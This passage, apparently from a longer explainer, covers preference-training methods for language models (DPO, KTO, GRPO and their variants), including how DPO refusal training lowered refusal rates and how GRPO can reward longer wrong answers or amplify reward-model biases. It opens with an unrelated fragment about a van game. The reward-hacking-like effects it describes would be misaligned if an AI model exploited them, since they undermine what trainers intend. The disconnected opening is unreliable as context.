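In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked another group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider how a path had turned out, including the van's luck in the tunnels. The question did not significantly move choices in that direction, but it significantly moved them towards regret, which ignores luck. Each group had nine or ten people, and the statistical tests counted individual choices instead of people, so these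 effects need replication before anyone relies on a particular wording.

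## Direct preference optimization and its absolute corrections

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss depends only on the difference between two answers, so it is more thoroughly relative than ordinary RLHF. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making the preferred answer less likely, and several later methods try to prevent this by restoring an absolute term.

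### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a total $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The log-ratio measures how much more likely the best policy makes an answer than the reference model does. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the $Z$ terms therefore cancel:

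$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and looked for the parameters that make the judges' choices most probable. The loss for one comparison is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l),$$

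where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each answer. The quantity $\hat r$ is called the implicit reward, because it plays the part of the reward model's score. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr].$$

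The bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down. The weight in front of it is largest when the implicit rewards rank the two answers in the wrong order, and it shrinks towards zero as training separates them. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on a learned reward at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. The DPO paper also proves, under mild assumptions, that the implicit reward can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. As in ordinary RLHF, losing that constant seems harmless.

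### What the cancellation permits

Suppose the chosen and rejected answers both start with a log-probability of −10, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss starts at $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.69. Training then moves the chosen answer to −12 and the rejected one to −20. The log-ratios are now −2 and −10, the implicit rewards differ by 0.8, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.8)$, or 0.37. The loss has fallen by almost half, even though the chosen answer has become 7.4 times less likely.

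The DPO loss would also be 0.37 if training had left the rejected answer at −10 and raised the chosen one to −2, even though the chosen answer would then have a probability of 14% instead of 0.0006%.

This freedom exists because the comparisons cover few of the possible answers. If judges compared every answer with every other, the gaps between the implicit rewards would fix every probability, since the probabilities have to add up to 1. But suppose a policy can give three answers, A, B and C, and the judges compare only A and B. If the data imply that A should be twice as likely as B, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% fit perfectly, and so do 2%, 1% and 97%.

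It's less obvious why training would ever take this option, given that every update explicitly pushes the chosen answer up. In a policy with a separate logit for each answer, training on a single pair always makes the chosen answer more likely. A language model instead uses the same parameters for all its answers, so pushing one answer down can drag another down with it. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step changes the log-probability of the chosen answer in proportion to

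$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

Suppose the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities point the same way, with length 1 for the chosen answer and 2 for the rejected one. The chosen answer's log-probability then changes by $1 - 2 = -1$ and the rejected answer's by $2 - 4 = -2$. Both fall, but the gap between them widens because the rejected answer's falls more.

### Training on "No" and getting "Yes"

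Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. Earlier work had attributed it to limited model capacity, to interference between many training examples or many tokens, or to the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations in a simpler setting. In each run, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, which presented a statement and asked whether the model agreed, with a one-token answer. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

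| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 99% to 3% | yes |

The last row shows the largest fall, but this fall is mostly harmless because the lost probability went to other spellings of the same word. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse answers. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it output "Yes". Razin and colleagues found similar results without the preliminary supervised training, so that training can't be the cause.

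Their explanation is geometric. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and gives each possible next token a score, or logit, equal to the inner product of the embedding with the token's own vector. To see how "Yes" can gain, suppose that the vectors for "No" and "Never" differ only in a coordinate for how negative a word is, which is −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Suppose also that training changes only the hidden embedding. The quickest way to raise "No" relative to "Never" is to lower the embedding's value on this coordinate. Lowering it by 2 reduces the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the model started with probabilities of 90% for "No" and 5% for each of the others, it now has 25% for "No", 0.2% for "Never" and 75% for "Yes".

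The tokens that gain most generally have vectors that point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When those two vectors are similar, their shared part cancels, and the difference may have little to do with why the chosen token was right. Training also changes the token vectors, which by itself raises the chosen token's probability, so whether displacement occurs depends on which effect is larger.

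When answers are many tokens long, it is much harder to tell where the freed probability goes. The two answers in the earlier example started with less than 0.01% of the total probability between them, so the amount they lose themselves is trivial. Behaviour changes because the probabilities of other answers move with theirs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured this after a single training step on one pair. Answers similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while the probability of an unrelated answer hardly changed. Displacement towards paraphrases would do no damage, which may be one reason DPO often works well despite displacement.

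Later work has confirmed the pattern, but its cause is less settled. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the dominant influence of rejected answers on the loss. In the example above, where the log-probabilities are −12 for the chosen answer and −20 for the rejected one, a tiny change in the rejected answer's probability affects the loss about 3,000 times as much as an equal change in the chosen answer's. Cho and colleagues' method bounds the rejected answer's influence. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) seeks replacements for the KL divergence that would resist displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes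 displacement as a critical issue.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement matters most when the answers that gain probability are dangerous. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model ranked refusals above answers that complied, and a reward model ranked the pairs in which both answers refused or both complied.

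DPO on these pairs lowered the models' refusal rates when it was meant to raise them. On the training prompts, Gemma's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The researchers weren't also training the models to be more helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never", and in both cases the opposite answer became more likely.

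To identify the harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues defined a similarity score from the model's hidden embeddings, the centred hidden embedding similarity or CHES. If $a$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position of the chosen answer, and $b$ is the same sum for the rejected answer, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = a \cdot b - \|a\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the expression for a small training step, with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A high score therefore predicts that the chosen answer's probability will fall. Training on groups of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores, drawn from two standard sets of comparisons, supported this prediction. The higher the group's score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, and in the groups with low scores they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer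 into the other didn't predict displacement, so similarity in wording doesn't explain it.

The refusal experiment used a version of the score corrected for answer length. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen answer's probability also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as 5%, but keeping more brought the problem back.

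Discarding at least 85% of the data is a drastic remedy. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high scores, so keeping only pairs with one of each might achieve much of the benefit without computing the scores. The models were also small, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement is common. Many developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction-following.

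### Restoring an absolute term

Filtering changes the data but not DPO's loss. Other researchers have changed the loss so that it also depends on each answer's absolute probability.

DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model, and is otherwise the same as DPO. In the example, the penalty would apply to the fall from −10 to −12.

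Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, replaced the comparison with a question about one answer at a time. Imagine drawing an answer either from the reference model or from the ideal policy, with equal chances, and guessing which it came from. In their noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), the policy's guess that it came from the ideal policy is $\sigma(\hat r)$. With one chosen and one rejected answer, the loss is

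$$L_{\text{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_l).$$

The two terms that contain $\hat r_w$ push it in opposite directions and balance at $\hat r_w = \log 2$, so the chosen answer's reward has a target above its starting point. The rejected answer's reward is only pushed down, and the push weakens as that reward falls.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, set a target for both answers. Their calibrated DPO keeps a comparison term and adds two squared errors. With $u = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each answer, the loss is

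$$L_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log \sigma(u_w - u_l) + \left(u_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(u_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target log-ratios are +5 and −5, so the chosen answer should become about 148 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 1/148 as likely.

The table compares the three losses at $\beta = 0.1$. The gap between the two answers is the same in the last two rows.

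| Change in log-probability (chosen, rejected) | DPO | NCA | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (start) | 0.69 | 1.39 | 50.7 |
| −2, −10 | 0.37 | 1.25 | 74.0 |
| +2, −6 | 0.37 | 1.22 | 10.0 |

The displaced policy in the middle row scores worse than no training under Cal-DPO, but under NCA it still scores better than no training and only slightly worse than the policy in the last row. However, NCA resists further displacement because, in the middle row, it pushes the chosen answer up about 2.4 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down, whereas DPO always pushes the two equally.

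These methods restore an absolute measure of how likely an answer is compared with its probability under the reference model, but they don't restore an absolute reward. Chen and colleagues' method, NCA, can also learn from numerical ratings, but only the differences between ratings affect the loss, so adding 10 to every rating of a prompt's answers changes nothing. Under NCA's ideal solution, the best answer to a prompt never becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, however poor that answer is.

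### What the corrections gain

The largest reported gains are in mathematics and other reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained two models on comparisons between solutions to reasoning problems and averaged their scores on eight tests. Xiao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on UltraFeedback, a general collection of comparisons.

| Model and test | Before | DPO | Corrected method |
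|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, eight reasoning tests | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 (NCA) |
| Mixtral-8×7B, the same tests | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 (NCA) |
| Zephyr-7B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 28.1 | 21.8 | 34.9 (Cal-DPO) |
| Zephyr-7B, precise instructions (IFEval) | 3.2 | 10.5 | 21.7 (Cal-DPO) |

In two of the four rows, DPO made the model worse. Both groups' explanation is that the chosen answer in reasoning tasks is usually a correct solution, so lowering its probability means unlearning something useful. NCA raised the larger model only 1.6 points above its starting score, so most of its advantage over DPO there comes from avoiding the drop that DPO caused.

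The case for absolute corrections is weaker for chat and summaries. Chen and colleagues compared NCA, an absolute method, with InfoNCA, which extends DPO to several rated answers and uses only their relative likelihood. When both were trained on the same ratings, InfoNCA scored 7.63 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, and NCA scored 7.52. InfoNCA also did better on AlpacaEval, 92.4% against 90.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that NCA suits tasks where good answers are rare and the policy should stay close to them, while DPO may suit tasks where the data contain only relative preferences.

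Xiao and colleagues also tested DPO-Positive and DPO with an added term that directly rewards the chosen answer's probability. GPT-4 compared each trained model's outputs with those of the model before DPO and with the chosen answers in the data. The table gives the average of the two win rates.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 65.9% | 63.3% |
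| DPO plus likelihood of the chosen answer | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| Cal-DPO | 67.5% | 69.1% |

Directly rewarding the chosen answer's probability made the results worse on both tasks, and DPO-Positive hardly changed them. If the chosen answer's falling probability were DPO's main weakness here, all three corrections should have helped. Cal-DPO's advantage may therefore come from something else, such as its limit on how far the rejected answer's probability can fall. Cal-DPO's inventors ran this comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

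### Learning from answers marked good or bad

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers that someone has marked good or bad, such as with a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, instead of from comparisons (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*). These labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons, and a good answer can be used for training without a bad one to pair with it.

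The method takes its name from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. People value an outcome $z$ by its distance from a reference point $z_0$, the level above which it counts as a gain and below which it counts as a loss:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0. \end{cases}$$

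These exponents and multipliers are the median values from experiments with monetary gambles. They make a gain of \$100 worth about 58 and a loss of \$100 worth about −129, which is why most people would refuse to bet \$100 on a coin toss.

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. In place of money they put the log-ratio $u$ between the policy and the reference model:

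$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(u - z_0)\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0 - u)\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.} \end{cases}$$

Training maximizes the average of $v$. The reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average of $u$ over the policy's own answers. So a good answer has a high value if it has gained more probability than the policy's answers have on average. DPO fits the same framework, but its reference point is the rejected answer.

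The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ could reproduce people's greater sensitivity to losses, but by default both are 1. When good and bad examples are unequal in number, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that give the good ones between 1 and 1.5 times as much total influence as the bad ones. This is the reverse of loss aversion, so the method resembles human judgement in its reference point and S-shaped curve, not in its weights.

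Estimating the reference point exactly would require sampling answers from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that this estimate is biased, but note that people's expectations are biased too, since they depend heavily on the answers a person has recently judged.

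The direction of the update is absolute, because a good label always raises the answer's probability and a bad label always lowers it. The reference point determines the size of the update. The table uses one good answer with a log-ratio of 5, at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Reference point | Value of the answer | Size of the push, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 100% |
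| 20 | 0.18 | 60% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 4% |

KTO's reference point differs from the baseline in REINFORCE, which pushes down an answer with a positive reward if that reward is below average. KTO never pushes down an answer labelled good, but it learns very little from one whose implied reward is far below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as mostly an advantage, because a good label may be wrong if the policy finds the answer very unlikely. But it also means KTO can fail to learn from correct labels on difficult examples.

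They also suggest that the reference point stops the policy from bluntly raising the probability of good answers, since the KL divergence would rise too and cancel the gain. But training treats the reference point as a fixed number at each step, so it only changes how much each example counts and does not push the policy to keep the KL divergence low.

### KTO against DPO

In most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues took existing comparisons and relabelled every chosen answer as good and every rejected one as bad. KTO alone did better than DPO alone for Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, even though it discards the pairing. The difference was significant for the smallest and largest models. For the Pythia family there was no significant difference.

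The table shows results for a Zephyr model trained on UltraFeedback, including versions of KTO with one part changed. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with DPO's curve, $\log \sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |

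Removing the reference point lowers KTO's score by about 4 points on each test, but KTO still scores well above DPO. Replacing the S-shaped curve with DPO's lowers the scores by more than twice as much, to about DPO's level. Unlike the S-shaped curve, DPO's keeps producing large updates on examples that the policy gets badly wrong. KTO's advantage here therefore seems to come mainly from making little or no update on such examples, and less from the reference point or from having absolute labels.

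The labels make KTO more flexible. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good answers when training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving most bad answers without a good partner. KTO still did better than DPO once they increased the weight on the remaining good answers. In a separate experiment, a simplified reinforcement-learning method with a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one matched DPO on all but the 30-billion-parameter model. Such crude labels can evidently provide most of the useful information in these data sets' comparisons.

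Other results are less favourable to KTO. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it scored lower than DPO on MT-Bench (7.12 against 7.34) but higher on AlpacaEval (91.9% against 90.6%). Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expect DPO to do better when comparisons contain little noise and few contradictions, and say that no single loss is best everywhere.

The theoretical argument for KTO from contradictory judgements is also weaker than it first appears, because DPO, like KTO, raises the majority's choice relative to the alternative. *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* proves that if most judges prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A, the best policy under DPO can still make B more likely than A, whereas KTO's updates raise A relative to B. But if 60% of judges prefer A and $\beta$ is 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so B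 stays ahead only if the reference model made it more than 58 times as likely as A.

Later work applies KTO to tasks where answers are naturally right or wrong. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, adapts it to improve the factual accuracy of models that reason before they answer.

### When both answers are bad

A comparison between two bad answers still has a winner. Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take, and both answers give a dangerous dose, but one is written more clearly. If the judge chooses the clearer answer, a method trained on the comparison gets no signal that it should avoid both.

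On the first training step, the policy is still identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero. DPO, NCA and Cal-DPO then push the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal strength. KTO does the same if the comparison has been converted into one good and one bad label, and DPO-Positive behaves like DPO because its penalty is zero. All five methods therefore move the parameters in the same direction and differ only in step size, though larger differences appear on later steps.

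| Method | Clearer dangerous answer | Other dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pushed up, but may fall | Pushed down |
| DPO-Positive | Pushed up, with a penalty if it falls | Pushed down |
| NCA | Pushed towards $\hat r = \log 2$ | Pushed down |
| Cal-DPO | Pushed towards $u = +1/2\beta$ | Pushed towards $u = -1/2\beta$ |
| KTO, converted comparison | Pushed up | Pushed down |
| KTO, both marked bad | Pushed down | Pushed down |

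The corrections to DPO make this case worse. DPO allows the dangerous winner to lose probability, whereas DPO-Positive penalizes that loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, Cal-DPO's target would make the dangerous answer 148 times as likely as before, and NCA's would make it 1,024 times as likely. The corrections depend on the assumption that chosen answers deserve protection. That assumption is reasonable for correct solutions to mathematics problems, which may be why the corrections help most there.

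Numerical ratings don't automatically solve the problem. NCA uses only the gap between ratings, so it treats 2 and 1 out of 10 the same as 10 and 9. Cal-DPO could make better use of them, because when the true rewards are known, it replaces its standard targets with each answer's reward divided by $\beta$. On a scale with a meaningful zero, rewards of −1 and −3 would give both answers negative targets. But for ordinary comparisons, Xiao and colleagues assign every winner a reward of ½ and every loser −½, which puts zero midway between them without any evidence that it belongs there.

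KTO can learn that both answers are bad if someone labels them as bad. For simplicity, Ethayarajh and colleagues marked every chosen answer as good, an approach they call naive. They also prove that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt leaves the judges' predicted choices unchanged but changes the answers' values relative to a fixed reference point. Comparing the two dangerous answers, however many times, therefore cannot show that both are unacceptable. When answers have ratings, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest marking those below a threshold as bad.

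Some data sets have annotators make this judgement explicitly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human comparisons across several tasks and languages, has the same "Neither response is valid" option as HelpSteer2-Preference. Annotators are told to use it only when both answers deserve a helpfulness rating of 1 or 2. If the answers follow the prompt without a critical error, annotators have to state a preference, even if both answers are mediocre.

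DPO's loss needs a chosen answer, so developers can only leave out a pair in which both answers are bad. KTO can use the pair as two examples of bad answers. However, making both less likely doesn't determine which other answers become more likely. If the policy had only one other answer to the question about medicine, that answer would become more likely whether it gave the right dose or a worse one. Ethayarajh and colleagues also observed that KTO lowers the log-ratios of both good and bad answers when the learning rate is too high, so displacement can happen with KTO too.

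The refusal experiment included real pairs in which both answers were bad because neither refused the unsafe request. Razin and colleagues trained both chat models separately on these pairs, and refusal rates fell about as far as they had on the full data set. The rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, where every chosen answer was acceptable. Marking unacceptable pairs would therefore have removed only some of the harmful examples, because training on two good answers that are too similar can also reduce refusals.

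## Group-relative policy optimization

DPO and its variants usually learn from answers collected and judged in advance. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy generates several new answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares their scores. The scores can be absolute, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct, but the update depends only on how each answer scored relative to the rest of its group.

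### From scores to advantages

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length. The standard algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a critic, a second network trained alongside the policy. GRPO needs no critic because its baseline is the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt.

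For each prompt, the policy generates $G$ answers, and a program or a reward model gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then calculates the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This advantage replaces the reward minus the baseline in the REINFORCE update. In *DeepSeekMath*, each group had 64 answers. Lambert explains that GRPO often needs many samples per prompt because the advantage is entirely about an answer's value relative to its peers.

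The table shows the advantages for a group of eight answers, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In a group of eight answers, a correct answer is reinforced seven times as strongly when it is the only correct one as when seven are correct. If all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, the policy learns nothing from the group.

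The table would look the same if correct answers scored 11 and wrong ones 10, or 1 and −1. Subtracting the average makes an update unaffected by a shift in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation makes it unaffected by the size of the reward gap too. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that with only two answers, the advantages depend only on which one scored higher. For example, scores of 0.51 and 0.50 have a mean of 0.505 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 1 and 0.

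In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps still matter. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, whereas scores of 0, 1 and 6 give −0.89, −0.51 and +1.40. GRPO therefore treats rewards as an interval scale, but with a new zero and unit for every prompt. Range adaptation in people is similar, with the context in place of the prompt.

Each answer's own reward is part of the group mean, which seems to break the rule that a baseline must be independent of the sampled answer. But this does no harm, because

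$$r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) = \left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)\bigl(r_i - \text{mean of the other rewards}\bigr).$$

Before the division by the standard deviation, the update is therefore the same as with a proper baseline, only slightly smaller.

In the earlier example, a reward model scores two poems 3 and 1 and two medical answers 12 and 10. Subtracting each group's mean turns both pairs into +1 and −1. According to *BASIS* (2026), a related algorithm, REINFORCE++, instead subtracts one average for the whole batch, which can be a poor estimate for an individual prompt. Here that average is 6.5, so the algorithm would make both poems less likely and both medical answers more likely. As with any baseline, these effects cancel out over many samples, but they add noise.

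### Weight on easy and hard prompts

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. In a group of eight answers, the advantages of the correct ones add up to 4 if four are correct, and to 2.65 (66% as much) if one or seven are. Without the division, the totals would be 2 and 0.875, so the lopsided groups would count only 44% as much as the evenly split one. GRPO still learns most from prompts that the policy gets right about half the time, but the division gives very easy and very hard prompts more relative weight.

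This also changes what training maximizes. If $p$ is the policy's probability of answering a prompt correctly, the undivided update follows the gradient of $p$, and training raises the average success rate. With very large groups, GRPO's average update is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right).$$

Raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, then counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%.

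Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias. They also criticize GRPO for dividing each answer's push by the number of tokens in the answer. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the push that it would get in a 100-token wrong answer, so the policy can reduce the penalty for being wrong by writing a longer answer.

Their version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on mathematics questions with each algorithm and tested both resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight GPUs, and it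 scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition.

Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the difficulty bias. Wrong answers became shorter, as one would expect from removing the division by length.

The extra weight on hard prompts may not be a mistake. A developer who wants a model to solve new kinds of problems may care more about raising its success rate from 1% to 2% than from 50% to 51%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes raising the advantage of rare correct answers on hard prompts further. GRPO's weights are symmetric, so a prompt with a success rate of 10% counts as much as one with 90%. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that asymmetric weights can work better, particularly for models trained from scratch.

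### Groups with no signal

GRPO treats a group of eight correct answers the same as a group of eight wrong ones, because in each group every reward equals the mean. Under absolute rewards, the two groups should have opposite effects. Groups with identical rewards are common when problems are very easy or very hard. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and a group of 64 contains none 53% of the time.

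The answers in a group all get zero advantage only when their scores tie. A reward model almost never gives two different answers exactly the same score, so in a group of eight bad answers, the least bad ones still get a positive advantage. Comparisons between two bad answers have the same problem. A pass/fail test avoids it by giving all eight answers the same failing score, but then the policy can't learn from them.

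*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards uniform groups. The algorithm keeps sampling prompts until it has filled the batch with groups that have both correct and wrong answers, a procedure called dynamic sampling. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, with 16 answers per prompt, and tested it on the 2024 AIME. Ordinary GRPO reached 30%. Four other changes, mostly to the treatment of long answers and the limits on each update, raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%. DeepSeek had trained the same model to 47% in twice as many steps.

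The researchers added the changes one after another, so the 8 points measure what dynamic sampling contributed on top of the others, not what it would do alone. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling required substantially more computation without improving accuracy. The paper suggests that the procedure can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. But DAPO keeps or discards each group as a whole, so this explanation doesn't fit the original method.

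*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises another objection, that discarding uniform groups concentrates training on prompts of middling difficulty, but ordinary GRPO has the same bias. A uniform group contributes nothing to the update even if it stays in the batch, and replacing it with a group from the same pool of prompts makes the average update larger without changing its direction. The bias comes from giving every prompt the same number of answers. Reinforce-Ada's adaptive sampling addresses it more directly by varying that number, so that the policy can also learn from prompts it rarely gets right.

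Comparing answers within a group can't reinforce a correct answer that the policy never produces. This may help explain why training in *DeepSeekMath* increased how often the model's most common answer was correct, but not how often at least one of several attempts was correct. The paper concludes that training made the model better at choosing among answers it could already find, and did not give it new abilities.

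### When small differences become large updates

Razin and colleagues found that policies learn slowly from reward models with closely spaced scores, even when those models rank every answer correctly. GRPO largely removes this problem by rescaling the scores in each group to the same spread. This helps when small score differences reflect real differences in quality, but when they reflect errors in the reward model, the policy learns those errors faster.

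Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found that GRPO can harm image-generation models by magnifying small differences in reward. The reward models they studied gave very similar scores to images made from the same prompt. For example, GRPO would turn scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same advantages it would give to scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage.

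Random errors in the scores would partly cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias would not. With one reward model, the images became unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising, and with another, the colours became oversaturated. Wang and colleagues argue that shrinking the advantages would only slow this, since training would still favour small increases in an unreliable score.

Their solution is to have a different reward model compare every pair of images in a group and pick the better one. Each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In their experiments, this reduced the visible damage and raised the overall score by 5.84% on UniGenBench, a 600-prompt test that they built and that another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, helps to score. The gains were about 12% for logical reasoning and nearly 13% for writing text in images.

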